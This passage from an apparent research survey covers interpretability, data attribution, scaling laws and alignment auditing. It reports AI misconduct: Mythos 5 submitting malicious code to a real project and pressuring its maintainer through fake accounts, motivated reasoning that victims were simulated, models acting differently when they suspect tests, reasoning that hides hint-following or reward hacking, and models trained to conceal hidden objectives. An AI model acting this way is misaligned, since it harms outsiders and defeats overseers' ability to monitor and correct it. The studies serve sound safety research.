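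To study evaluation awareness, they changed conditions that should make a model more or less likely to treat a scenario as a test. They read descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. The model counted as aware in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Steering towards awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations where they tried it. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations where they tried it.

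These results support using NLAs to compare conditions, but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test. In one scenario where Opus 4.6 could commit blackmail, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because the 50 positions often did not include the relevant passage.

The most convincing uses combine a description with evidence from another method. In one test, Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the answer to a sum, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator. An attribution graph independently showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the question, and that they influenced the final answer more than the calculator's result did.

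## Behavioural experiments and models' own explanations

Anyone who can prompt a model can look for the causes of its behaviour, even without access to its activations. The researcher changes one thing in the prompt, runs both versions many times and compares how often the behaviour occurs. Many runs are needed because a language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

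### Changing one thing in the prompt

*Would This Change Your Answer?*, by Karvonen and colleagues, examines a mistake the open model Gemma-3-27B made when explaining a script. The script's randomNum function multiplies a random fraction by one number, rounds down and adds another number. Given 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. The script named the two numbers "max" and "min", which may have misled Gemma. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers to the original prompt, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b".

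The difference between the rates is 0.83, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{30} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{30}} \approx 0.07$$

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from 70 to 97 percentage points. This formula is unreliable for rates near 0 or 1, but a more reliable one gives 62 to 92 points, which is still a large effect. If the counts had been 15 and 12, the difference would have been 10 points, with an interval from −15 to 35. Narrowing that interval to 10 points either side would take about 190 samples of each version.

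One edit usually leaves several explanations open. The mistake might have come from the words "max" and "min" themselves or from any names that suggest a range. "Upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not, which favours the broader explanation. Including an edit that should make no difference also helps, because some details of the output, such as a character's name in a story, change after almost any rewording.

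Trying many edits makes false discoveries more likely. If 15 edits have no effect and each has a 5% chance of seeming to have one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. The most promising edit therefore needs to be retested on fresh samples. These experiments are cheap, and CHIVE, a pipeline that automates them, costs about $1–2 per behaviour. They give direct evidence about which inputs cause a behaviour, but not about how the network turns them into an answer.

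### Replaying a security incident

The same method works on behaviour that spans hundreds of steps. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a practice network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

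Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it might have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. If so, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident.

On long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited it and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. In every version, they replaced misleading words, such as "personas" with "people". They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the task never mentioned it, and that an attack would affect real people.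 They ran Mythos 5 at each of nine levels of clarification, 25 times per level.

With all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs, though the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people, but its behaviour didn't change.

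The model's behaviour did change when the researchers added a section saying that the maintainer was a real outsider and telling the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 then continued in only 3 of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 30%.

Missing information therefore can't explain the attack by itself, because the model continued even when it had enough information to answer the questions correctly. The word "personas" wasn't necessary either. However, the edited summary still had a ranked list of next steps that included the attack, so the model may partly have been following its own notes. Deleting the list while keeping the clarifications would test this. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so some of the runs they counted may not have ended in an attack.

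Another possibility is that the model came across new evidence during the replay that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers questioned it after every turn, and as the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. They then had another model, Claude Opus 5, judge the results of Mythos 5's actions without seeing its reasoning. Claude Opus 5 judged the results to be evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, neutral in six, and evidence for a link in one.

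Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in motivated reasoning, reaching whichever conclusion allows it to finish the task. In support, they list 15 kinds of invalid argument that the tested models gave for the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model. In 90% of its answers, for example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers suspect that training rewarded such reasoning, but they had no information about the training and call their evidence for this indirect.

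The gap between what the models said and what they did also depended on the question they were asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap. Answers to a single question are therefore a poor measure of what a model has recognised.

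### Planted hints and written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before answering, and people often read it as an explanation of the answer. Prompt experiments can test whether that explanation is accurate, because they show independently what influenced the answer. The researcher adds a hint to the prompt, selects the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted one, and scores the model by the share of those cases in which its reasoning mentions the hint.

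Miles Turpin and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the user suggested an answer to a multiple-choice question. In another, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was "(A)". These cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length, more often acknowledge what influenced their answers. In 2025, James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. In another 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint and corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the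 time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%.

Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young also found that three automatic ways of scoring the same reasoning gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%, so small differences between models or between studies mean little.

Written reasoning can still be useful when it fails to mention a hint that changed the answer. A simple hint can change an answer without any written working. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR repeated the test with hints that a model could use only by working something out first, and the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. Written reasoning is therefore a better guide to long calculations than to influences that need no working, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

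Some of those simple influences matter for safety. Chen's team trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. In the replays of the AISI incident, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs included reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. Someone monitoring only for open discussion of harm would have missed the other attacking runs.

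### Explanations that predict other answers

Hint tests check whether an explanation mentions one known cause. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed a broader test, counterfactual simulatability, which checks whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though its answer about penguins is correct.

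Precision is the share of these predictions that match the model's real answers. The researchers also measured generality, the variety of questions an explanation helps with. An explanation that only restates the answer can be precise but not general. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had low precision, and precision did not correlate with how convincing people found the explanations. Rewarding a model for explanations that people like may therefore not make its explanations more accurate.

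Peter Hase and Christopher Potts (2026) trained models by rewarding them for reasoning that helped another model predict their answers to changed prompts. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. A model can do well on hint tests by learning to mention one kind of cue, but its answer to an ordinary question can have many unlisted causes. Success on hint tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can explain its behaviour in general. More varied training may help, since models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on many different prompt experiments also improved on hint questions, which were not part of that training.

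### Reports about internal states

A model can describe its behaviour accurately without access to its own computation, just as an outside observer can. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues therefore tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and a second model to predict the first one's answers from the same kind of data. The first model did better, which suggests that it used information about itself that the second lacked. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

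A model's explanations of how it computed something are harder to trust. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Neither the attribution graph for this sum nor the rival account based on trigonometry involves carrying. The model probably reproduced an explanation it had learned from human writing.

To test a model's reports about its internal states, researchers need to know what those states are. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic set the state himself by adding a steering vector for a concept to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. When the vector represented text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It noticed the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection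 from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 control trials.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer. When asked about the word, the model usually answered that it was an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, it more often answered that the word was intentional. This is evidence that the model's report depended on those activations, but it also means that altering them can produce a false report.

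*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reproduced the 20% result on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Performance collapsed when the model had to pick the concept from a list, or when the researchers reworded the question about whether they had injected anything. But the model could sort injections into four levels of strength with up to 70% accuracy (chance is 25%). Some models may therefore detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content. All these tests used artificially strong signals, and models still usually failed to report them correctly, so a model's denial is weak evidence that a state is absent.

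### Untested situations and models that recognise tests

Because a replay tests only one situation, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% or less for the other six, including GPT-5.5, which never did so in 500 runs. But the reasons for stopping in GPT-5.5's reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, so the model might still attack where doing so was easier.

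The more recent Anthropic models also had low rates, at 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. But they suspected a test of their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The improvement could come from better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. Suspicion can also raise the rate, because a model may do things in a simulation that it wouldn't do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

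Counting how often models recognise tests does not show how much that recognition changes their behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's own audit linked signs of test awareness to a choice or action in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5, but objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. To estimate that effect, researchers have to vary the awareness itself, by making the same scenario more or less realistic or by steering the model's activations, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

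## Training data, training dynamics and scaling

Prompt experiments can show what triggers a behaviour, but not why the model learned it. Anthropic's team guessed what to look for, and so found the half-translated training examples that probably made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian. Data attribution methods are meant to find such examples without a guess.

### Estimating the influence of a document

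The ideal experiment removes a document, retrains the model and compares the results, but this takes a full training run for every document. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the outcome from the finished model. For a training document $d$ and a query $q$ (a prompt and the answer a researcher wants to explain), the score is

$$\tau(d,q) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

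The two gradients give the directions in weight space along which the loss on the query $q$ and the loss on the document $d$ change fastest. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A positive score means that training on $d$ lowered the loss on $q$.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data, which limits how far one document can move the weights in sharply curved directions. Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures of 4 and 0.5, the document's gradient is (2, 1) and the query's is (1, 1). The dot product of the gradients is 2 + 1 = 3, mostly from the first weight. The inverse Hessian divides each term by its curvature, so the score becomes 2/4 + 1/0.5 = 2.5, mostly from the second weight.

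For a model with 4 billion weights, $H$ has 16 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. $H$ may also have no inverse, because some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, so the curvature in those directions is zero. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so $H$ can also have negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the usual substitute, $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number called damping. $G$ never has negative curvature, and adding $\lambda I$ guarantees an inverse.

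A further approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from much smaller ones. Roger Grosse and colleagues used it on models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In larger models, the most influential passages more often shared an idea with the query, not just its words. But when a passage reversed the order of the query's key phrases, its influence fell almost to zero.

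TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the network as a linear model around its final weights. It uses random projection to compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients and leaves only a small matrix to invert. TRAK then averages the results over several separately trained models.

Park's team judged methods by the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between models' predicted and real outputs. To compute it, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and predict each model's output on a query by adding up the scores the method gave the documents in its subset. If four documents score 3, 1, 0 and −2, the predictions for models trained on the first two, the first and last, and the last two are 4, 1 and −2. The method gets a perfect 1 if the models' real outputs rank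 in the same order. Training so many models makes the test impractical for large language models.

### Fragile estimates and a different question

Samyadeep Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image networks but often wrong for deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50, and very imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on the regularisation and the choice of test images.

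Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined these experiments and suggested that the validation procedures may have caused some of the apparent fragility. Retraining is a noisy standard because two runs with different random seeds can differ by more than the effect of one document.

Juhan Bae and colleagues gave a more fundamental reply in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They showed that the damped estimate answers a different question from retraining. It approximates the weights that minimise

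$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}L(d,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ is the finished model's weights, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D_i$ measures how far the output on example $i$ has moved. The model starts at $\theta^s$ and becomes worse on document $d$, while its other outputs and its weights stay close to what they were. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates match the resulting change in the model well, even where they match the results of retraining badly.

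Training-data attribution methods are good enough for finding mislabelled examples or passages worth reading. They don't show that a model would lack a behaviour if developers had left a particular document out, because the model might have learned the same thing from other documents.

### Language models and the text-matching baseline

A document that taught a model a fact usually contains the words of that fact, so text search is the obvious baseline. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In early tests on language models, it often beat influence methods. *DATE-LM* (2025) argued that word overlap had made those tests too easy for BM25. It corrupted labels consistently to remove the overlap, and attribution methods then beat both BM25 and a comparison of the model's internal representations.

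Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, varied one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned each fact only from that fact's own documents. They asked about each fact in wording that no training document used. The score was the share of the $N$ documents teaching a fact that ranked in the top $N$.

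With one document per fact, TRAK scored about 0.9 and EK-FAC 0.70. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC fell to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the questions lowered TRAK's score to nearly zero. In a second task about rules for sorting objects, no gradient method scored above 0.32. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names and attributes in the invented facts.

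Some of the fall may be legitimate. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one changes very little, so each should have a low score. Documents that teach nothing about the fact should score even lower, but they often didn't.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. The gradient of the usual loss on a token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. A token the model has learned to predict with probability 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, while one it predicts with probability 0.5 gets 0.5. The tokens that state the learned fact therefore contribute very little to the gradient, and averaging over the whole document reduces their contribution further.

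They replaced the loss with one that lacks this factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, plain gradient similarity scored 0.01. The new loss alone raised this to 0.35, the token selection alone to 0.30, and both together to 1.00. Across methods and settings, the two changes added 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also improved results by up to 4.9 times on an outside benchmark that checks attributions by retraining, so the gain isn't limited to the invented facts.

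Finding exact copies of training text in a model's answer doesn't require gradients. OLMoTrace, which Barez and colleagues describe, finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in trillions of tokens of training text. It uses an alphabetically sorted index, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons. A match shows that the model could have copied the passage, but not how the model combined sources into a new answer.

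Text search is the sensible first step, but it can't find every cause of a model's behaviour. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's hidden bias from data that seems unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers the other model wrote, so there are no shared words to find. Removing a category of data and retraining is still the strongest test. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, researchers filtered out documents likely to teach targeted biological knowledge, and models with 6.9 billion weights did not acquire it. This test needs care, because changing some documents can change what the model learns from the rest. In one setting, adding one person's private information made the model about 7.5 times more likely to memorise other people's.

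### Watching an ability form

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. Researchers can compare them to link a new ability to a change inside the model. The best-known case is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. After "A B C A B", it uses the earlier "A B C" to predict "C". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it.

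In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text (in-context learning), and the loss curve had a small bump. Because these changes could have had a common cause, the researchers gave attention direct access to the previous token, which lets induction heads form within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models made the sudden improvement earlier in training.

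This is unusually good evidence, because the explanation predicted the result of an experiment on training. The evidence is strongest for small models, since it was mostly correlational for large ones. The theory also did not predict when the heads would appear in an ordinary training run.

A sudden improvement can also hide gradual change. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied memorised its training examples long before it abruptly became able to solve new ones, a pattern known as grokking. Throughout training, they tracked the loss using only the five frequencies that the finished network relies on, and the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed. A rise in the second loss means the network is coming to depend on the general algorithm even for sums it had memorised.

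Memorisation took about 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, both quantities showed the algorithm forming, while ordinary test loss stayed flat. The jump came only afterwards, as the network discarded what it had memorised. Researchers could have used these progress measures to anticipate the jump thousands of passes ahead, but defining them required first studying the finished network to learn which frequencies mattered.

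The local learning coefficient doesn't require knowing the algorithm. It measures how much the weights can vary without raising the loss. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{c}$$

and the exponent $c$ is the coefficient. With one weight and a loss of $w^2$, the range of good weights is $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ wide, so $c$ is 0.5. A loss of $w^4$ is flatter at the bottom and gives 0.25. A lower coefficient roughly means a simpler solution.

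In small transformers, the estimated coefficient changes when known structures form. Barez and colleagues call this evidence largely retrospective, because researchers matched the changes to events they had already identified. Nobody has shown that the coefficient can predict such a transition.

Some methods forecast what larger models will do, usually without explaining the mechanism. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a task makes an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then predict from small models whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times more compute. Stella Biderman and colleagues used smaller models and early checkpoints to forecast which passages a large model would memorise. They argue that avoiding misses matters most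 in such forecasts, because a miss could mean training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a small trial run.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a short stage of training, and researchers can often get the model from before and after it. A crosscoder compares the two by training a single sparse autoencoder on both. Each latent has one strength $z_j$ but a separate direction for each model:

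$$\hat{h}_{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}_{\text{tuned}} = \sum_j z_j\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}$$

In 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed that many latents whose directions have a length near zero in the base model are artefacts of the sparsity penalty. Such latents seem to represent something that fine-tuning added. Suppose a concept has strength 0.15 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned one. A penalty of 0.4 takes 0.2 off each, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which leaves 0 and 0.8. The concept now looks new, although fine-tuning only strengthened it. The base model may also express the same concept through different latents.

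The team checked each suspicious latent by measuring how much its direction helped reconstruct the base model's activations. They also replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest latents. This change removed most of the artefacts and revealed latents specific to the chat model, including one for false information and several for different kinds of refusal.

A simpler comparison can work when the fine-tuning is narrow. In another 2025 study, Minder and colleagues gave the original and fine-tuned models the same unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data in format and content. An AI agent with access to the differences was much better at identifying the purpose of the fine-tuning than agents that could only prompt the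 models. The tests included models with 1 to 32 billion weights that had been trained on false facts or secret words.

The trace probably comes from overfitting, since every fine-tuning example pushes the activations in the same direction whatever the input. Mixing in unrelated training text weakened it considerably. An auditing method that reads planted behaviours from models with this trace may therefore do much worse on a model trained on a broad mixture of text.

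### The scaling law and its correction

Scaling laws leave out mechanisms and predict a model's loss from its size, its data and the compute used to train it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, found that the loss follows a power law. With the best choice of model size for each amount of compute $C$,

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

so ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11%. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times more compute, the model should grow 5.4-fold and the training data only 1.9-fold.

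In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a law with separate terms for the number of weights $N$ and of training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that no amount of scale removes. Their results implied that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for ten times more compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task.

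Hoffmann's team attributed Kaplan's result to a learning-rate schedule that didn't match the length of the runs, which made short runs look worse than they should have. In 2024, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of the gap between the two results to Kaplan's team leaving embeddings out of the count of weights. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model's weights. Both laws fitted their own data well, so a good fit didn't ensure sound recommendations for much larger models.

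### Are sudden abilities real?

Loss falls smoothly with scale, but some abilities seem to appear all at once. Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of examples in 2022, including tasks on which models stayed near chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method often creates the jump. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the probability that the whole answer is right rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

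More than 92% of the sudden abilities identified on a large benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Switching to a smoother metric removed the jumps in arithmetic performance, and choosing a harsh one created jumps in image networks that had shown none.

This explains many of the graphs, but a user who needs a correct ten-token answer still sees one model fail and a slightly larger one work. Predicting that change from a smooth metric requires a very precise forecast, since raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the success rate from 35% to 60%. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found tasks on which, even with smoother metrics, models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold. Induction heads show that a real change in mechanism can be abrupt, although this change happens during a single training run, not between models of different sizes.

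### The 2026 break in the trend

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's base models on a fixed sample of its own code and proposed it as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and models began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76 (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.40 and 0.47 for the correct token.

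*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and takes one year at the new rate.

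A power law predicts that loss will fall ever more slowly as compute grows steadily, so anyone who extended the earlier trend was badly wrong about 2026. It is less clear whether the scaling law itself failed, because it relates loss to compute and the graph shows only dates. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute.

In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the fall in loss. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute that had become available in the meantime. This fits the data, since the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also lists measurement problems, including a possible change in how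 the models split text into tokens and a small test sample, but doubts that they explain the fall.

Better training methods could also cause a break in the trend, because they change the constants in the scaling law. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from 2024, extended scaling laws to include such improvements and found that growth in compute had contributed even more to earlier progress. If AI systems now speed up research on training methods, the past rate of improvement is a poor guide to the future rate.

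Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave capabilities uncertain. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now at Anthropic, considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but stresses that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still rises about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

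Loss can also improve faster without a matching change in measured capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that loss began improving four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend, but that METR found no matching break in two broad capability indices. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which can raise test scores without changing the loss.

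Scaling laws remain useful to a developer who is choosing a model size and has run smaller models with the same data and methods. They are much less useful for forecasting what AI will be able to do in a given year, because that also requires predicting how much compute developers will use, how their methods will improve and which abilities will come with a given loss. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's graph, nobody had predicted where on it each ability would appear.

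## Comparing tools on the same auditing and prediction tasks

Researchers usually judge a family of methods by its own standard, such as how accurately a transcoder reconstructs a layer. To compare families, they give several investigators the same task but different tools, and count how often each succeeds. The gain from adding a tool is called its uplift. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and people or AI agents who don't know what the behaviour is try to find it.

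### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model.

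The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which of the two mattered more. Four teams are also too few for a reliable comparison, and the same people can't play again because they would already know the answer.

AI agents can repeat an auditing game as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning solved the same game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

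Interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated their scores. The agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, so the most helpful tools for agents may not be the most helpful for people.

### AuditBench

AuditBench extends the game to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. For each behaviour, some models learned it from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents describing what the assistant does. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, either using only examples of good denials or, more harshly, by also penalising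 confessions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers compared 13 set-ups, running each one 16 times on each model.

Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best set-up, scaffolded text completion, reached 58.0%. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the chat format, which can reveal things the model hides when it answers as an assistant. In the scaffolded version, a second language model writes many different openings and the investigator sees all the results. Text completion without the second model did no better than chat.

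The success of white-box tools depended on how the models had been trained. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat. On conversation-trained models with the same milder training, they changed success by less than one point. With the harsher training, they lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

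Scaffolded text completion had an advantage on document-trained models, succeeding in more than 80% of runs. Those models had learned their behaviour from raw text, which is also what text completion makes them produce. On conversation-trained models with the harsher training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

The comparison also favours the scaffolded tools. The investigator could give the second model a hint about which prompts to write, while the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle worked from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only when a user claims to work at Anthropic may never show up in the activations from those prompts. AuditBench therefore measures how useful particular tools are in their current form, and white-box tools might do better with a better design.

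### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Their transcripts suggest several reasons for it.

Agents often leave a good tool unused. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had plain text completion, it never used the tool. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

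Noisy tools can also draw an agent away from a better strategy. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator's overall success rate was 22.3%, well below that with chat alone. In another set-up, investigators that read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool, questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone.

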